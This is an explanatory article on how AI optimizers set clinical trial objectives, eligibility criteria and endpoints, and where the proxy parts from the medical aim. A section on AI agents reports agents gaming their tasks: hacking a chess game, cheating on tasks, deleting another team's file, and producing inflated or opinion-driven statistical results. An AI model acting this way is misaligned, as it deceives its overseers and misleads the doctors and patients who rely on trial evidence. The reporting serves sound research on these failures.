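# Specification failures when AI optimizes clinical trial design and patient selection

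## What a clinical trial is for, and where AI now shapes it

A clinical trial is an experiment that measures what a treatment does to the people who take it. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) use trial results to decide whether a company may sell a drug, and doctors use them to decide which patients should get it. Each trial has a sponsor, the company or institution responsible for it. Before the first patient enrols, the sponsor must decide who may take part, which hospitals and clinics (the trial's sites) will recruit them, what to measure, and how many people the trial needs.

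Sponsors now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help with these decisions, typically a machine-learning model trained on past trials or medical records. The sponsor gives the system an objective, which is a quantity to maximize or minimize, such as the number of months until enrolment is complete. This quantity is a proxy for something harder to measure, in this case a trial that gives a trustworthy answer soon. The system can do very well on the proxy while the trial becomes a worse guide to whether the drug helps the patients who will eventually take it.

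### How a trial produces evidence

Suppose a company gives a new heart failure drug to a thousand patients and watches what happens. It would learn little about the drug, because some patients would have improved or died anyway. So the trial needs a control arm, a group that gets a placebo or an existing treatment, and patients must be assigned to the arms at random. Randomization tends to produce groups that are similar in everything that affects the outcome, including things nobody thought to measure. Most trials also use blinding, which keeps patients and staff from knowing who is taking what. FDA's *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), the US edition of a guideline for Europe, Japan and the United States, treats randomization and blinding as the main defences against bias. Bias is anything systematic in the design, conduct or analysis of a trial that pulls the estimated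 effect away from the true one.

A trial's endpoint is the outcome it measures, such as death or admission to hospital. A surrogate endpoint is a laboratory value or scan result used in place of a direct measure of how patients feel, function or survive. When the endpoint is the time until an event, statisticians usually report a hazard ratio, which is the rate of the event under treatment divided by the rate under control. A hazard ratio of 0.75 means that patients on the drug have the event at three quarters of the rate of patients in the control arm. For a harmful event such as death, a ratio below 1 favours the drug.

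Luck can still produce a difference between two identical treatments, or hide a real one, and this is why size matters. By convention a sponsor accepts a 5% chance of declaring a useless drug effective, and a 10 to 20% chance of missing a real effect. Power is the chance of not missing it, so 80 to 90%. For a trial with two equal arms, a standard approximation gives the number of events the trial has to observe:

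events = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio the sponsor expects, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% error rate, and 1.28 corresponds to 90% power. The numerator is about 42. A trial of a drug with an expected hazard ratio of 0.75 needs about 508 events, while one with an expected hazard ratio of 0.65 needs about 227. The number of participants then depends on how often events happen. If one participant in ten has the event during the trial, 508 events require about 5,080 people; if one in five does, they require about 2,540. A sponsor who wants a smaller trial can therefore look for patients in whom the drug works better, look for patients at higher risk, or switch to a more common endpoint. All three choices are legitimate, but they also change what the trial tests.

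Internal validity is the degree to which a trial correctly measures the drug's effect in the people enrolled. External validity, or generalizability, is the degree to which the result holds in the target population, the patients who would receive the drug if regulators approved it. Randomization protects internal validity but not external validity, because it only determines which arm people join after they have been enrolled. In E9, FDA acknowledges that no trial represents its future users perfectly, because geography, timing and the practices of particular clinics always affect it, and recommends reducing those influences where possible.

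Two trials of the same drug can both be correct and still produce different results because they estimate different effects. Some patients taking a heart failure drug, for example, will stop because of side effects. One trial might count their later hospital admissions, and so measure the effect of prescribing the drug. Another might estimate what would have happened had everyone kept taking it. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), an addendum to the older E9 guideline, recommends that sponsors define the question with an estimand, a precise statement of the treatment effect that the trial sets out to estimate. An estimand specifies the treatments under comparison, the population, the endpoint, how to summarize the endpoint across each group, and how to handle events such as stopping the drug. The addendum also recommends that sponsors settle the clinical question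 first and then choose data and methods to fit it.

That order matters a lot once an optimizer is involved. Eligibility criteria, the written rules on who may enter, set one part of the estimand, the population, and the choice of endpoint sets another. An AI system that adjusts these settings to get a smaller or faster trial can replace the original question with one that is easier to answer, even if the resulting trial's statistics are impeccable.

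### Specification failure, and two faults that resemble it

Suppose the same heart failure drug has a hazard ratio of 0.65 in patients under 75 and 0.95 in older patients, so it does almost nothing for the older group (these are invented numbers). If each group contributes half of the events, the hazard ratio across everyone is roughly 0.79, and a trial open to all ages needs about 720 events. A trial restricted to the younger patients needs 227. An AI system told only to minimize the size of the trial will therefore exclude everyone 75 or older. The resulting hazard ratio of 0.65 will be correct for the people enrolled. But if doctors then prescribe the drug to 80-year-olds because of that result, those patients will get the side effects with very little benefit.

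This is a specification failure, in which an optimizer meets the objective it was given but misses the aim that the objective stood for. The idea comes from AI research. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective "without achieving the intended outcome". The idea is closely related to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. A specification failure doesn't require deceit or malfunction, and in the example the software worked perfectly.

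A prediction error is different from a specification failure. If a model forecasts that a clinic will enrol ten patients a month and the clinic enrols two, the sponsor needs a more accurate model. Greater accuracy does not fix a specification failure and may make it worse, because the model finds fast-enrolling clinics more reliably whether or not their patients resemble the people who will take the drug.

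In ordinary health care, for example, US health systems used a commercial algorithm to pick out patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) traced a large racial disparity to the algorithm's objective. The algorithm predicted the cost of care, but the health systems wanted to find illness, and the two diverge when access to care is unequal. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Predicting cost more accurately would not have closed the gap, because the algorithm would still have selected patients by cost.

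Deliberately giving up part of the aim is not a specification failure either. FDA notes in E9 that early in a drug's development, sponsors may draw participants from a very narrow subgroup to maximize the chance of seeing an effect, but that participants in confirmatory trials, which are meant to provide firm evidence for approval, should mirror the target population more closely. A narrow early trial is a reasonable trade-off as long as everyone knows it is narrow. It becomes a specification failure if an optimizer carries the same narrow eligibility criteria into the confirmatory trial because they score well and nobody weighs the loss of representativeness.

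Outsiders can find it hard to tell a failure from a deliberate trade-off, because a sponsor may know that a criterion excludes most older patients without saying so. The most workable test is probably whether the protocol, the trial's written plan, states what the design gives up and why.

### Where sponsors use AI

EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists the uses of AI that drug developers have raised with European regulators in meetings, surveys and formal requests for advice. Several concern the choice of trial sites and patients. In one, machine learning predicts enrolment rates at possible sites so that the sponsor can choose those likely to finish sooner. Other tools predict clinical outcomes, and sponsors can use these predictions to explain some of the variation between patients in the analysis or to plan the size of the trial.

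The largest group of entries deals with measuring endpoints. AI systems score liver biopsies, joint X-rays, endoscopy videos and skin lesions, and some decide whether an event such as a cardiovascular death meets the trial's definition. The list also includes digital twins, which are computer models of individual patients, including one for Dravet syndrome, a severe childhood epilepsy. A sponsor can use a digital twin to estimate how a patient would have fared under the control treatment. An in silico trial extends this idea to a population of virtual patients. In the only entry on in silico trials, a developer mentioned them as a way to simulate long-term outcomes, without detailed discussion.

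Of the 38 entries under clinical development in EMA's list, 34 have "Confidential" where the tool's name should be, and two leave the space blank. The remaining two name MesoNet and HCCnet, which predict outcomes from tissue slides, and AIM-NASH, which measures disease activity in liver biopsies. For nearly all the other tools, nobody outside the company and the regulator can look up the objective, the constraints on it, or which trial used the tool, if any did. Many of the entries record early conversations. EMA does not present the list as comprehensive, and the list probably undercounts operational tools, since a sponsor has less reason to consult a regulator about ranking hospitals than about a new way of measuring the endpoint.

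The US FDA has proposed a pilot programme on AI in early-phase trials, and companies and academics have asked it to set specific metrics and goals, according to *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*, a notice from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff.

For each design decision, the table lists a number that an AI system might optimize and one way that number can diverge from the medical aim. These are possible failures, and the evidence for them varies widely from row to row.

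| Design decision | Number optimized | Medical aim behind it | How the two can part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting eligibility criteria | Size of the eligible pool, or the hazard ratio in past patients' data | Participants who resemble future users and can take the drug safely | The hazard ratio improves because the criteria shut out frailer patients who will later take the drug |
| Selecting patients by predicted outcome | Participants needed for a given power | An answer that exposes fewer people to an unproven drug | The result holds for the patients the model favours, and doctors prescribe to everyone else too |
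| Finding and screening patients in health records | Eligible patients found per hour of staff time | A chance to take part for every suitable patient | Patients with sparse records never come up |
| Choosing countries and sites | Predicted months to full enrolment | A prompt answer from typical medical settings | The fastest sites have unusual patients or different background care |
| Choosing and measuring endpoints | Speed or precision in detecting a difference | Patients who feel better, function better or live longer | The drug changes the measurement and leaves the illness alone |
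| Changing treatment assignment during the trial | Share of participants on the arm that is ahead | Better care for participants, with a fair comparison | A lucky early lead attracts assignments, and later patients differ from earlier ones |
| Testing the design in simulation | Simulated probability of a positive result | Early warning of a trial that cannot answer its question | The simulation repeats the errors in the data that shaped the design |

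### Three kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence would come from completed trials in which an AI system made or shaped a design decision, with enough published detail to compare the objective with the result. Little such evidence exists. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* (Knapen, van Kruchten and colleagues, 2026), a review centred on cancer trials, found that researchers had tested most tools only retrospectively and in single centres. It found no marketing authorization that rested directly on evidence newly generated by an AI system. The shortage of documented failures is therefore a poor guide to how often they happen, and there is also little direct evidence for the documented successes.

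Retrospective simulations are more common. Researchers use data from a finished trial or from routine care to estimate what would have happened if an AI system had made some of the choices. Aggarwal and Bhatt (2026), in *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*, describe one that used participants' data from SPRINT, a trial of blood pressure treatment, and IRIS, a trial in stroke patients with insulin resistance. The algorithm predicted who would benefit most and gave those people a higher chance of enrolment as the simulated trial progressed. The simulation needed 14 to 18% fewer participants and produced comparable estimates of the treatment effect.

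That is a benefit if it carries over to live trials, since fewer people would face the risks of an experiment. But the algorithm could choose only among people whom the original investigators had already enrolled, so the exercise provides no information about patients whom SPRINT and IRIS turned away. Aggarwal and Bhatt, who are optimistic about AI in trials, also ask how constantly changing entry criteria would affect generalizability. They describe an AI system that screened clinical notes for eligible heart failure patients with high accuracy at about eleven cents a patient, and another that judged possible endpoint events in the DELIVER heart failure trial and produced a hazard ratio of 0.76, against 0.77 from the expert committee. Both results show how well a tool reproduces an existing procedure, and a tool could do equally well on these tests even if the eligibility criteria or the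 endpoint were poor proxies.

The third body of evidence is older and involves no AI. Sponsors and investigators have long pursued fast enrolment, sensitive endpoints and responsive patients, and some of the consequences are on record. In 1998 FDA already referred in E9 to "many instances" of treatments that did very well on a proposed surrogate but turned out to harm patients. Cases like these are often the best documented, because the trials ran to completion and later trials checked the answer. They show that a given proxy can fail when people design trials around it, but they are weaker evidence of how often or how badly it will fail when an AI system designs them. Software can search far more combinations of criteria than a committee, which gives it more chances to find one that scores well for the wrong reasons. It can also apply a constraint, such as a minimum share of older patients,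 to every combination, if somebody thinks to specify it.

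## Writing the objective that the AI will optimize

An AI system that designs trials needs its objective written as a formula. A sponsor usually starts with a much looser question, such as whether a new drug helps people who have had a heart attack, and medical aims can get lost at any step between the question and the formula.

The first step is to state the estimand. Here it might be how much prescribing the drug on top of usual care changes the chance of death or another heart attack within a year among people who have already had one, counting events that happen after someone stops taking the drug.

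The next step in writing the objective is to list what everyone wants. Future patients want to know whether the drug helps people like them, and participants want a trial they can fit around a job. The sponsor wants approval soon, at a tolerable cost, and a large market afterwards. The regulator wants a true answer and enough data on side effects to write the label. These wishes conflict. Jackson (2026) points out in *AI Can Help Design Better Trials* that extra visits can strengthen the data but make a trial unrealistic for people who have jobs or live far away. Jackson asks of any optimized design, "Better for whom, and against which definition of success?"

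Each goal for the trial then needs a numerical measure. Cost and delay already have units. The value of the result to doctors could be measured by the margin of error on the drug's effect in each kind of patient. Rare harms are harder to measure, because a trial with 1,350 people on the drug will most likely see no cases of a side effect that strikes one person in 5,000. Goals that nobody can quantify tend to drop out of the objective at this stage without anyone deciding to remove them.

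Finally, the sponsor decides which numbers the system should maximize or minimize and which should be constraints. The system can give up some of one optimized quantity to improve another, but it must satisfy every constraint. Constraints therefore suit requirements that should not be compromised, such as the 5% limit on the chance of declaring a useless drug effective.

### What a typical sponsor objective leaves out

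A simple commercial objective looks like this:

score = (probability of a positive result × value of approval) − cost of the trial − (cost of a month's delay × months)

If approval is worth $2 billion, each extra percentage point in the probability of success is worth $20 million. The system will accept any design change that adds a point for less than $20 million, even if the change damages something the formula omits. The omissions include the drug's effect in people the trial excludes, harms that appear after the trial ends, whether the benefit lasts, and the burden on participants.

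A sponsor's objective can also reward a false positive result. *Optimizing Trial Designs for Targeted Therapies* (Ondra, Jobjörnsson and colleagues, 2016) defines one objective for a sponsor and another for a public health authority. Both subtract the cost of the trial, but the sponsor's revenue rises with the effect observed in the trial, while the public benefit depends on the drug's real effect. A useless drug with a false positive result therefore counts as a gain for the sponsor and a loss for the public. The sponsor's objective in *Adaptive designs for subpopulation analysis optimizing utility functions* also rewards false positives, since approval for the full population brings the same gain whether or not the drug works.

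Some AI systems have an even narrower objective. *ClinicalReTrial* (Xing, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks in several steps) that rewrite the protocols of failed trials. One agent diagnoses the failure, another proposes edits to eligibility criteria, doses or endpoints, and a third removes edits it judges unsafe. A prediction model trained on past trials then scores the remaining versions, and the system keeps the one with the highest predicted probability of success. The system therefore maximizes predicted success subject to a safety constraint, and its objective has no term for generalizability.

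The system turned 34 of 60 failed trials into predicted successes, at about 16 cents each. Those predictions came from the kind of model that had guided the edits, and that model is only moderately accurate. When it compares a successful trial with one that failed for lack of efficacy, it ranks the successful one higher about 75% of the time, or 68% when the failure was due to enrolment. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the model can produce false signs of improvement.

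One ClinicalReTrial case study concerns a trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide that was planned to last 260 weeks but failed to enrol enough people. ClinicalReTrial proposed shorter milestones, much as the drug's maker had done in a later trial that lasted 26 weeks and succeeded. This is a sensible fix for poor enrolment, but it changes the question the trial answers. Six months of data cannot establish whether the drug still controls blood sugar after five years, and the score includes no penalty for losing that information.

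### Group A and group B

Return to the heart attack drug, and suppose that 60% of the target population belongs to group A and 40% to group B. In group A, 10% of untreated patients die or have another heart attack within a year, and the drug cuts this to 7%. In group B the risk is 20% with or without the drug. For a trial that compares two risks, p₁ and p₂, with 80% power and a two-sided 5% error rate, the number of patients needed in each arm is roughly:

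n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A trial in group A alone compares a 10% risk on control with a 7% risk on the drug and needs about 1,350 patients per arm. In a trial open to everyone, the control risk is 14% (0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20%) and the risk on the drug is 12.2%, so it needs about 5,500 per arm. The trial becomes about four times as large mainly because including group B shrinks the average effect from 3 percentage points to 1.8, and the formula squares that difference.

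An optimizer told to minimize sample size will enroll only group A, just as the one in the heart failure example left out everyone 75 or older. The trial will report a 3-point benefit. But if a million patients in the same 60/40 mix then take the drug, it will prevent 18,000 events rather than the 30,000 implied by the trial result. Nobody will learn this from the trial, and reweighting its result to match the target population can't help, because it has no group B patients. The larger trial would have had about 2,200 of them in each arm, enough to estimate the effect in group B to within about 2.4 points.

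There is still a good case for the smaller trial. If the regulator limits the label to group A, and doctors respect the limit, everyone who gets the drug stands to benefit. The trial needs 2,700 participants instead of 11,000, and it doesn't give a useless drug to thousands of people in group B. It could even protect group B better than the larger trial would, since a positive average result might lead to approval for everyone. But this argument requires a good reason, from outside the trial, to believe that the drug does nothing for group B. If that belief is wrong, the narrow label will keep a drug that works from group B. Ondra and colleagues call it unethical both to test a drug in everyone when it only works in a subgroup and to restrict it to a subgroup when it works in everyone.

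Whether the sponsor's objective leads to harm depends on which patients the sponsor counts in the value term. Suppose value is the number of patients who can get the drug multiplied by the benefit the trial reports. Approval for group A alone is then worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 units, and approval for everyone after the larger trial is worth the same, 1.0 × 1.8. The system picks the cheaper trial and nobody is worse off. But if the sponsor expects to sell to everyone on the strength of the group A result, the value of the cheaper trial rises to 1.0 × 3 = 3 units, and the objective rewards applying the group A result to everyone. Ondra and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a trial in a subgroup can win approval only for that subgroup. A sponsor could build the same rule into its objective, but it would also have to exclude expected sales from off-label prescribing.

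### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In the group A example, the optimizer measured sample size perfectly, but the objective omitted an aim. Goodhart's law also covers cases where the objective includes a proxy for the aim, but optimizing the proxy makes it a poor measure of that aim. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four ways this can happen, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarize.

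Regressional Goodhart happens whenever the proxy is an imperfect measure of the goal. A clinic that enrolled twelve patients a month in its last trial, when the average was five, was probably both good and lucky. A sponsor who picks the clinics with the best records will see most of them enroll more slowly in the next trial. This form of Goodhart is the easiest to correct, because the sponsor can adjust each clinic's enrollment forecast towards the average.

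In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. Enrolling patients at somewhat higher risk gives a trial more events and therefore more power. An optimizer that keeps raising the risk will end up selecting patients too ill for the drug to help. This failure is hard to predict from historical data because few past trials enrolled patients that ill.

Causal Goodhart happens when the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing the proxy does not change the goal. For example, short trials may have succeeded more often because sponsors run them on fast-acting drugs. A model trained on records of those trials would score shorter trials higher, but shortening the follow-up for a slow-acting drug would not make the drug act faster.

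In adversarial Goodhart, someone with a different goal manipulates the proxy. If a sponsor ranks clinics by the number of eligible patients they report, clinics that want the contract have a reason to overstate their numbers. The AI system itself can also manipulate the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied language models trained against an imperfect score, but it left out adversarial Goodhart because its models were not capable enough to manipulate the score, though more recent models are.

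### Weights, constraints and Pareto fronts

Once a sponsor decides that group B matters, it can put the group into the objective in three common ways. To compare them, suppose the trial must keep its 1,350 group A patients per arm and can add group B patients to narrow the margin of error on the effect in group B.

| Margin of error on the effect in group B | Participants per arm |
|---|---|
| No information | 1,350 |
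| ±6 points | 1,690 |
| ±4 points | 2,120 |
| ±3 points | 2,720 |
| ±2 points | 4,420 |

These designs belong to a Pareto front, the set of designs for which any alternative that does better on one measure does worse on another.

A weighted sum assigns each measure a dollar value and adds the values up. At $50,000 per participant, the figure Ondra and colleagues use, narrowing the margin from ±6 points to ±3 costs about $100 million. The system will choose the narrower margin if the objective values each point at $40 million, but not if it values each point at $10 million. One number in the software therefore determines whether group B gets a usable answer, and the people who approve the protocol may never see it. A weighted sum also lets a large gain elsewhere, such as an earlier launch, outweigh the harm of ignoring group B altogether.

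Hard constraints avoid that. A rule that group B must supply at least 40% of participants would add 900 patients per arm and give a margin of about ±3.7 points, no matter how valuable an early launch was. Enrolment goals can work similarly. According to AJMC's *Why Cutting Trial Red Tape Won't Fix Clinical Trial Design* (2026), draft FDA guidance from 2024 would have required sponsors to set goals by race, ethnicity, sex and age, but as of July 2026 it was unclear whether FDA would finalize it. However, a constraint hides how the system meets it. The easiest way to fill the quota may be to enrol the youngest and healthiest people in group B, who look most like group A. The design will also usually stop at the threshold, because a constraint gives no credit for exceeding it.

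Computing the whole front lets people see the trade-offs before they choose a design, but the front only covers the measures someone chose as its axes. The all-comers trial, with 5,500 patients per arm and a margin of ±2.4 points for group B, looks wasteful on the measures in the table. Its extra group A patients would make the estimate for group A more precise and rare side effects easier to detect, but neither benefit is measured on an axis. Adding axes helps up to a point, but with eight or ten, nearly every design is best at something and the front no longer narrows the choice.

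Francisco Beca, the chief medical officer of QuantHealth, told AJMC that trial simulation is starting to remove the trade-off between speed and representativeness. In the table's example, a simulation that reliably predicted how group B responds would make it unnecessary to enroll most of the group B patients. But the simulation would need data on how people in group B respond to this particular drug, and there may be very little of it before the trial. The most workable approach is probably to set constraints for the few things with an agreed minimum and use a Pareto front for the rest, recording the chosen point and the reasons for it in the protocol.

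### AI agents and gaps in their instructions

AI agents that write and run their own code can do far more than a conventional optimizer, which can only adjust the settings it has been given, and several groups have tested how agents use this freedom. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's model o3, told to win at chess against a program it could not beat, hacked the game in 88% of runs.

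Cheating rates vary widely among newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and two of Google's November models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using.

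The wording of the task and the behavior of other agents also affect whether an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. This could matter for systems like ClinicalReTrial, which reuses the kinds of edit that scored well in earlier trials, but nobody appears to have tested for this effect there.

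A low cheating rate is good news, but it doesn't solve the group A problem, because even a perfectly honest agent told to minimize sample size would recommend a trial in group A. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating in its tests if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule, and this recommendation does neither. The definition in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026), which is satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, might cover the recommendation, but only if the agent had some way to know the intent.

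Tests of agents as statisticians are closer to trial design. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported statistically significant results between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with about 5% for an honest test of a single question fixed in advance. An agent can invalidate the test without intending to deceive, for example by seeing a larger effect in teenagers than in adults in the data and then deciding to study teenagers.

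Subtly worded requests may be more dangerous than outright requests for a significant result. Asher and colleagues (2026), as summarized in Balani and Panda's *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), found that two coding agents refused outright requests as misconduct. When the researchers reworded the request as a way of exploring uncertainty, the agents searched through many analyses and produced inflated estimates, with more inflation where the study design left more choices open. A stated belief can also bias an agent's analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) told agents to analyse data rigorously but gave them opposing opinions about, for instance, whether coffee is good for health. The agents reached conclusions that matched the opinions, and for 31 of 40 sampled analyses, a majority of expert reviewers found no major error.

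Randomization alone doesn't prevent this. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helped staff run randomized A/B tests. In some sessions it suggested dropping days with unfavourable results. Fixed rules seem to help. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), one agent was told to favour results that fitted a hypothesis. In 12 of its 20 analysis plans, it set no rule for what would count as support, and at least 10 of those 12 ended up supporting the hypothesis. When the agent wasn't given that instruction, 2 of the 9 plans without a rule ended up supporting it.

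Confirmatory drug trials already fix the main analysis in the protocol before anyone sees the results, and they collect new data. If an agent chooses a patient group by searching old records and the sponsor then randomizes new patients from that group, the trial's false-positive rate is still 5%, however the agent made its choice. The false-positive rates that Gunsilius and colleagues measured therefore don't apply to the final result of a trial. None of these experiments had an agent design a trial, so they don't provide a failure rate for that task either.

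The risk that does carry over arises earlier, when the agent chooses the population, endpoint and expected effect. It has many defensible options and a reason to prefer some of them. The expected effect may be too optimistic, since the best of many candidates usually comes out on top partly by luck. A regulator who reads the finished protocol sees one reasonable design, much as the reviewers in the experiment by Miao and colleagues saw one reasonable analysis. The agents in that experiment logged all 100 models they fitted before choosing one, with the code and the reasons for each. A sponsor could require the same record of every trial design its system scored, including the ones that kept group B.

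## Setting eligibility criteria

Eligibility criteria give an optimizer many choices. BOREAS, a trial of the drug dupilumab in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), had 47 criteria, and a designer could in principle keep, loosen or drop each one. Many trials probably exclude too many people. *RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) cites studies in which restrictive criteria excluded 63% of lupus patients, 86% of outpatients with depression and up to 88% of candidates for trials in preclinical Alzheimer's disease. Some exclusions protect people, but others are there out of habit. In Stanford HAI's *AI Expands the Reach of Clinical Trials* (2021), the data scientist James Zou says that criteria differed even between trials of the same cancer at the same stage, and that some were "just copied and pasted from previous studies".

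Software that could identify pointless exclusions would let more patients into trials with little downside. But the same software can find exclusions that make a drug look good, and its objective determines which kind it searches for.

### Trial Pathfinder

Most current work on data-driven criteria builds on Trial Pathfinder, which Ruishan Liu, Zou and colleagues at Stanford and the drug company Genentech published in *Nature* in 2021. It uses real-world data (records from routine care) to imitate a randomized trial, a method called trial emulation. To emulate a lung cancer trial, the software finds patients who received the trial's drug and patients who received the comparison treatment, then removes everyone who fails the trial's criteria. Because doctors chose these treatments, the two groups differ from the start. Emulations usually compensate with propensity scores, which estimate the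 probability that a patient with given characteristics would get the drug. Weighting patients by these scores balances the characteristics that the records contain. The software can then compare survival in the two groups by computing a hazard ratio.

Trial Pathfinder repeats this for many combinations of criteria and gives each criterion a Shapley value. This value is the average change in the hazard ratio from adding that criterion to every possible combination of the others. Here is an invented example with two criteria.

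| Criteria applied | Hazard ratio for death |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 |
| Normal platelet count | 0.82 |
| No brain metastases | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.77 |

The platelet criterion raises the hazard ratio by 0.02 on its own and by 0.01 when the brain metastases criterion is already in place, so its Shapley value is +0.015. The brain metastases criterion lowers the ratio by 0.04 on its own and by 0.05 when the platelet criterion is already in place, so its value is −0.045. Trial Pathfinder keeps criteria with negative values, so it would drop the platelet criterion and keep the brain metastases criterion. The trial would gain patients, and its expected hazard ratio would improve from 0.77 to 0.76.

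The team ran this on the records of 61,094 people with advanced non-small cell lung cancer. According to *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design*, only about 30% of the patients who received the treatments met the original trials' criteria. Relaxing the criteria doubled the eligible pool and lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05. (*The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* reports a rise of 0.05, but a rule that discards criteria with positive values should lower the ratio.) The larger pool included more women, older people and minority patients. Many common exclusions, such as those based on laboratory results, barely affected the drugs' apparent benefit.

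A hazard ratio for death is a poor guide to side effects, so the team also looked at 22 earlier cancer trials with more than 11,500 participants. Stanford HAI reports that about the same share of participants withdrew because of side effects whether a trial's criteria were strict or loose. This is somewhat reassuring, but everyone in those trials had passed some version of the criteria, so the comparison is weak evidence about patients far outside the usual limits. People can also suffer a good deal from side effects without withdrawing.

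Wider access was a by-product of the rule. In lung cancer, few criteria made the drugs look much better, so the rule discarded many of the criteria. In the heart failure example from the first section, the drug does almost nothing for people aged 75 or older, so an age limit would have a strongly negative Shapley value and Trial Pathfinder would keep it.

Wider criteria may also change enrolment less than they change the eligible pool. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* points out that doctors may prefer to recruit younger patients with fewer other illnesses, whatever the protocol allows.

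### The same rule in myeloma, asthma and COPD

Other groups have since applied the method to other diseases. *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria* (2024) tested a revised version in multiple myeloma with two sources of patient data. It confirmed that the method could identify some criteria to relax, mainly those about earlier complications and laboratory tests. It also noted that data quality matters and that safety needs as much attention as efficacy.

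In *Data-driven trial design*, Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues (2026), all employees of the drug company Pfizer, applied the method outside cancer. They emulated two trials of dupilumab, BOREAS and QUEST, the second of which was in asthma. The outcome was the rate of exacerbations (bad flare-ups) on dupilumab divided by the rate on standard treatment.

| | COPD patients | COPD rate ratio | Asthma patients | Asthma rate ratio |
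|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real randomized trial | – | 0.77 | – | 0.54 |
| Emulation with no trial criteria | 388,051 | 0.65 | 915,154 | 0.61 |
| Emulation with every criterion the records could support | 4,333 | 0.51 | 115,761 | 0.48 |
| Emulation with the criteria the Shapley rule kept | 118,739 | 0.35 | 219,580 | 0.43 |

The pool of eligible COPD patients grew to 27 times its size under the full criteria. An index of how well the pool matches ordinary patients in age, sex, race and ethnicity rose from 0.12 to 0.31 for COPD and from 0.12 to 0.58 for asthma.

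The effect estimates are harder to accept. Makgoeng and colleagues write that the ratios changed by less than 10% from the original trials, but their own figures show a fall of 55% for COPD and 20% for asthma. A sponsor who planned a new COPD trial around the optimized estimate would make it much too small. The formula in the first section gives about 38 exacerbations for a trial designed to detect a ratio of 0.35 and about 615 for one designed to detect 0.77, though it is only a rough guide when one patient can have several exacerbations.

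If anything, the drug should have looked weaker in the emulation than in BOREAS. BOREAS enrolled COPD patients with a high count of eosinophils (a type of white blood cell), which indicates a particular kind of inflammation, and the emulation could not apply that criterion. Asthma is one possible explanation for the strong result. Dupilumab was approved for asthma in 2018 and for COPD only in 2024, and the trial's asthma exclusion would have ruled out 45% of the COPD patients taking it in these records, compared with 11% of those on standard treatment. If people with both diseases do well on the drug because of their asthma, excluding them makes the drug look less effective, and the Shapley rule will drop the exclusion. The trial would then admit more people but still overstate the drug's effect on COPD.

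Makgoeng and colleagues looked for hidden bias with E-values. An E-value is how strongly some unmeasured factor would have to be associated with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away the whole effect. For a ratio RR below 1, the formula is:

E = 1/RR + √[1/RR × (1/RR − 1)]

A ratio of 0.51 gives an E-value of 3.3 and a ratio of 0.35 gives 5.2. The E-value is calculated from the estimated ratio alone, so anything that lowers the ratio, including luck and bias, raises the E-value. The team takes these high values as a sign of robustness, but the rise from 3.3 to 5.2 is not evidence that the optimized estimate is more reliable.

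### Criteria from individual treatment effects

Whereas Trial Pathfinder starts from a list of criteria, Li, Lee and colleagues start by estimating how much each patient would gain from a drug, then look for criteria that pick out those who would gain most. Their July 2026 paper, *Optimizing Clinical Trial Protocols Using EHR-Derived Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, tests this method by using Mayo Clinic records to emulate DAPA-HF, a trial of dapagliflozin in 4,744 people with heart failure.

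The model predicts a patient's risk of death from their characteristics and whether they took the drug. It makes two predictions for each patient, one with the drug and one without, and the difference is the drug's estimated effect on that patient. Nobody can check this estimate directly, because each patient either took the drug or didn't. A decision tree, which sorts patients by yes-or-no splits, then finds a cut-off between patients who seem to benefit and those who seem worse off. More trees turn these two groups into criteria that a trial could use. The criteria for the group that seemed to benefit were based on having type 2 diabetes, not taking MRAs (a class of heart failure drugs), and having no recent heart attack or stroke.

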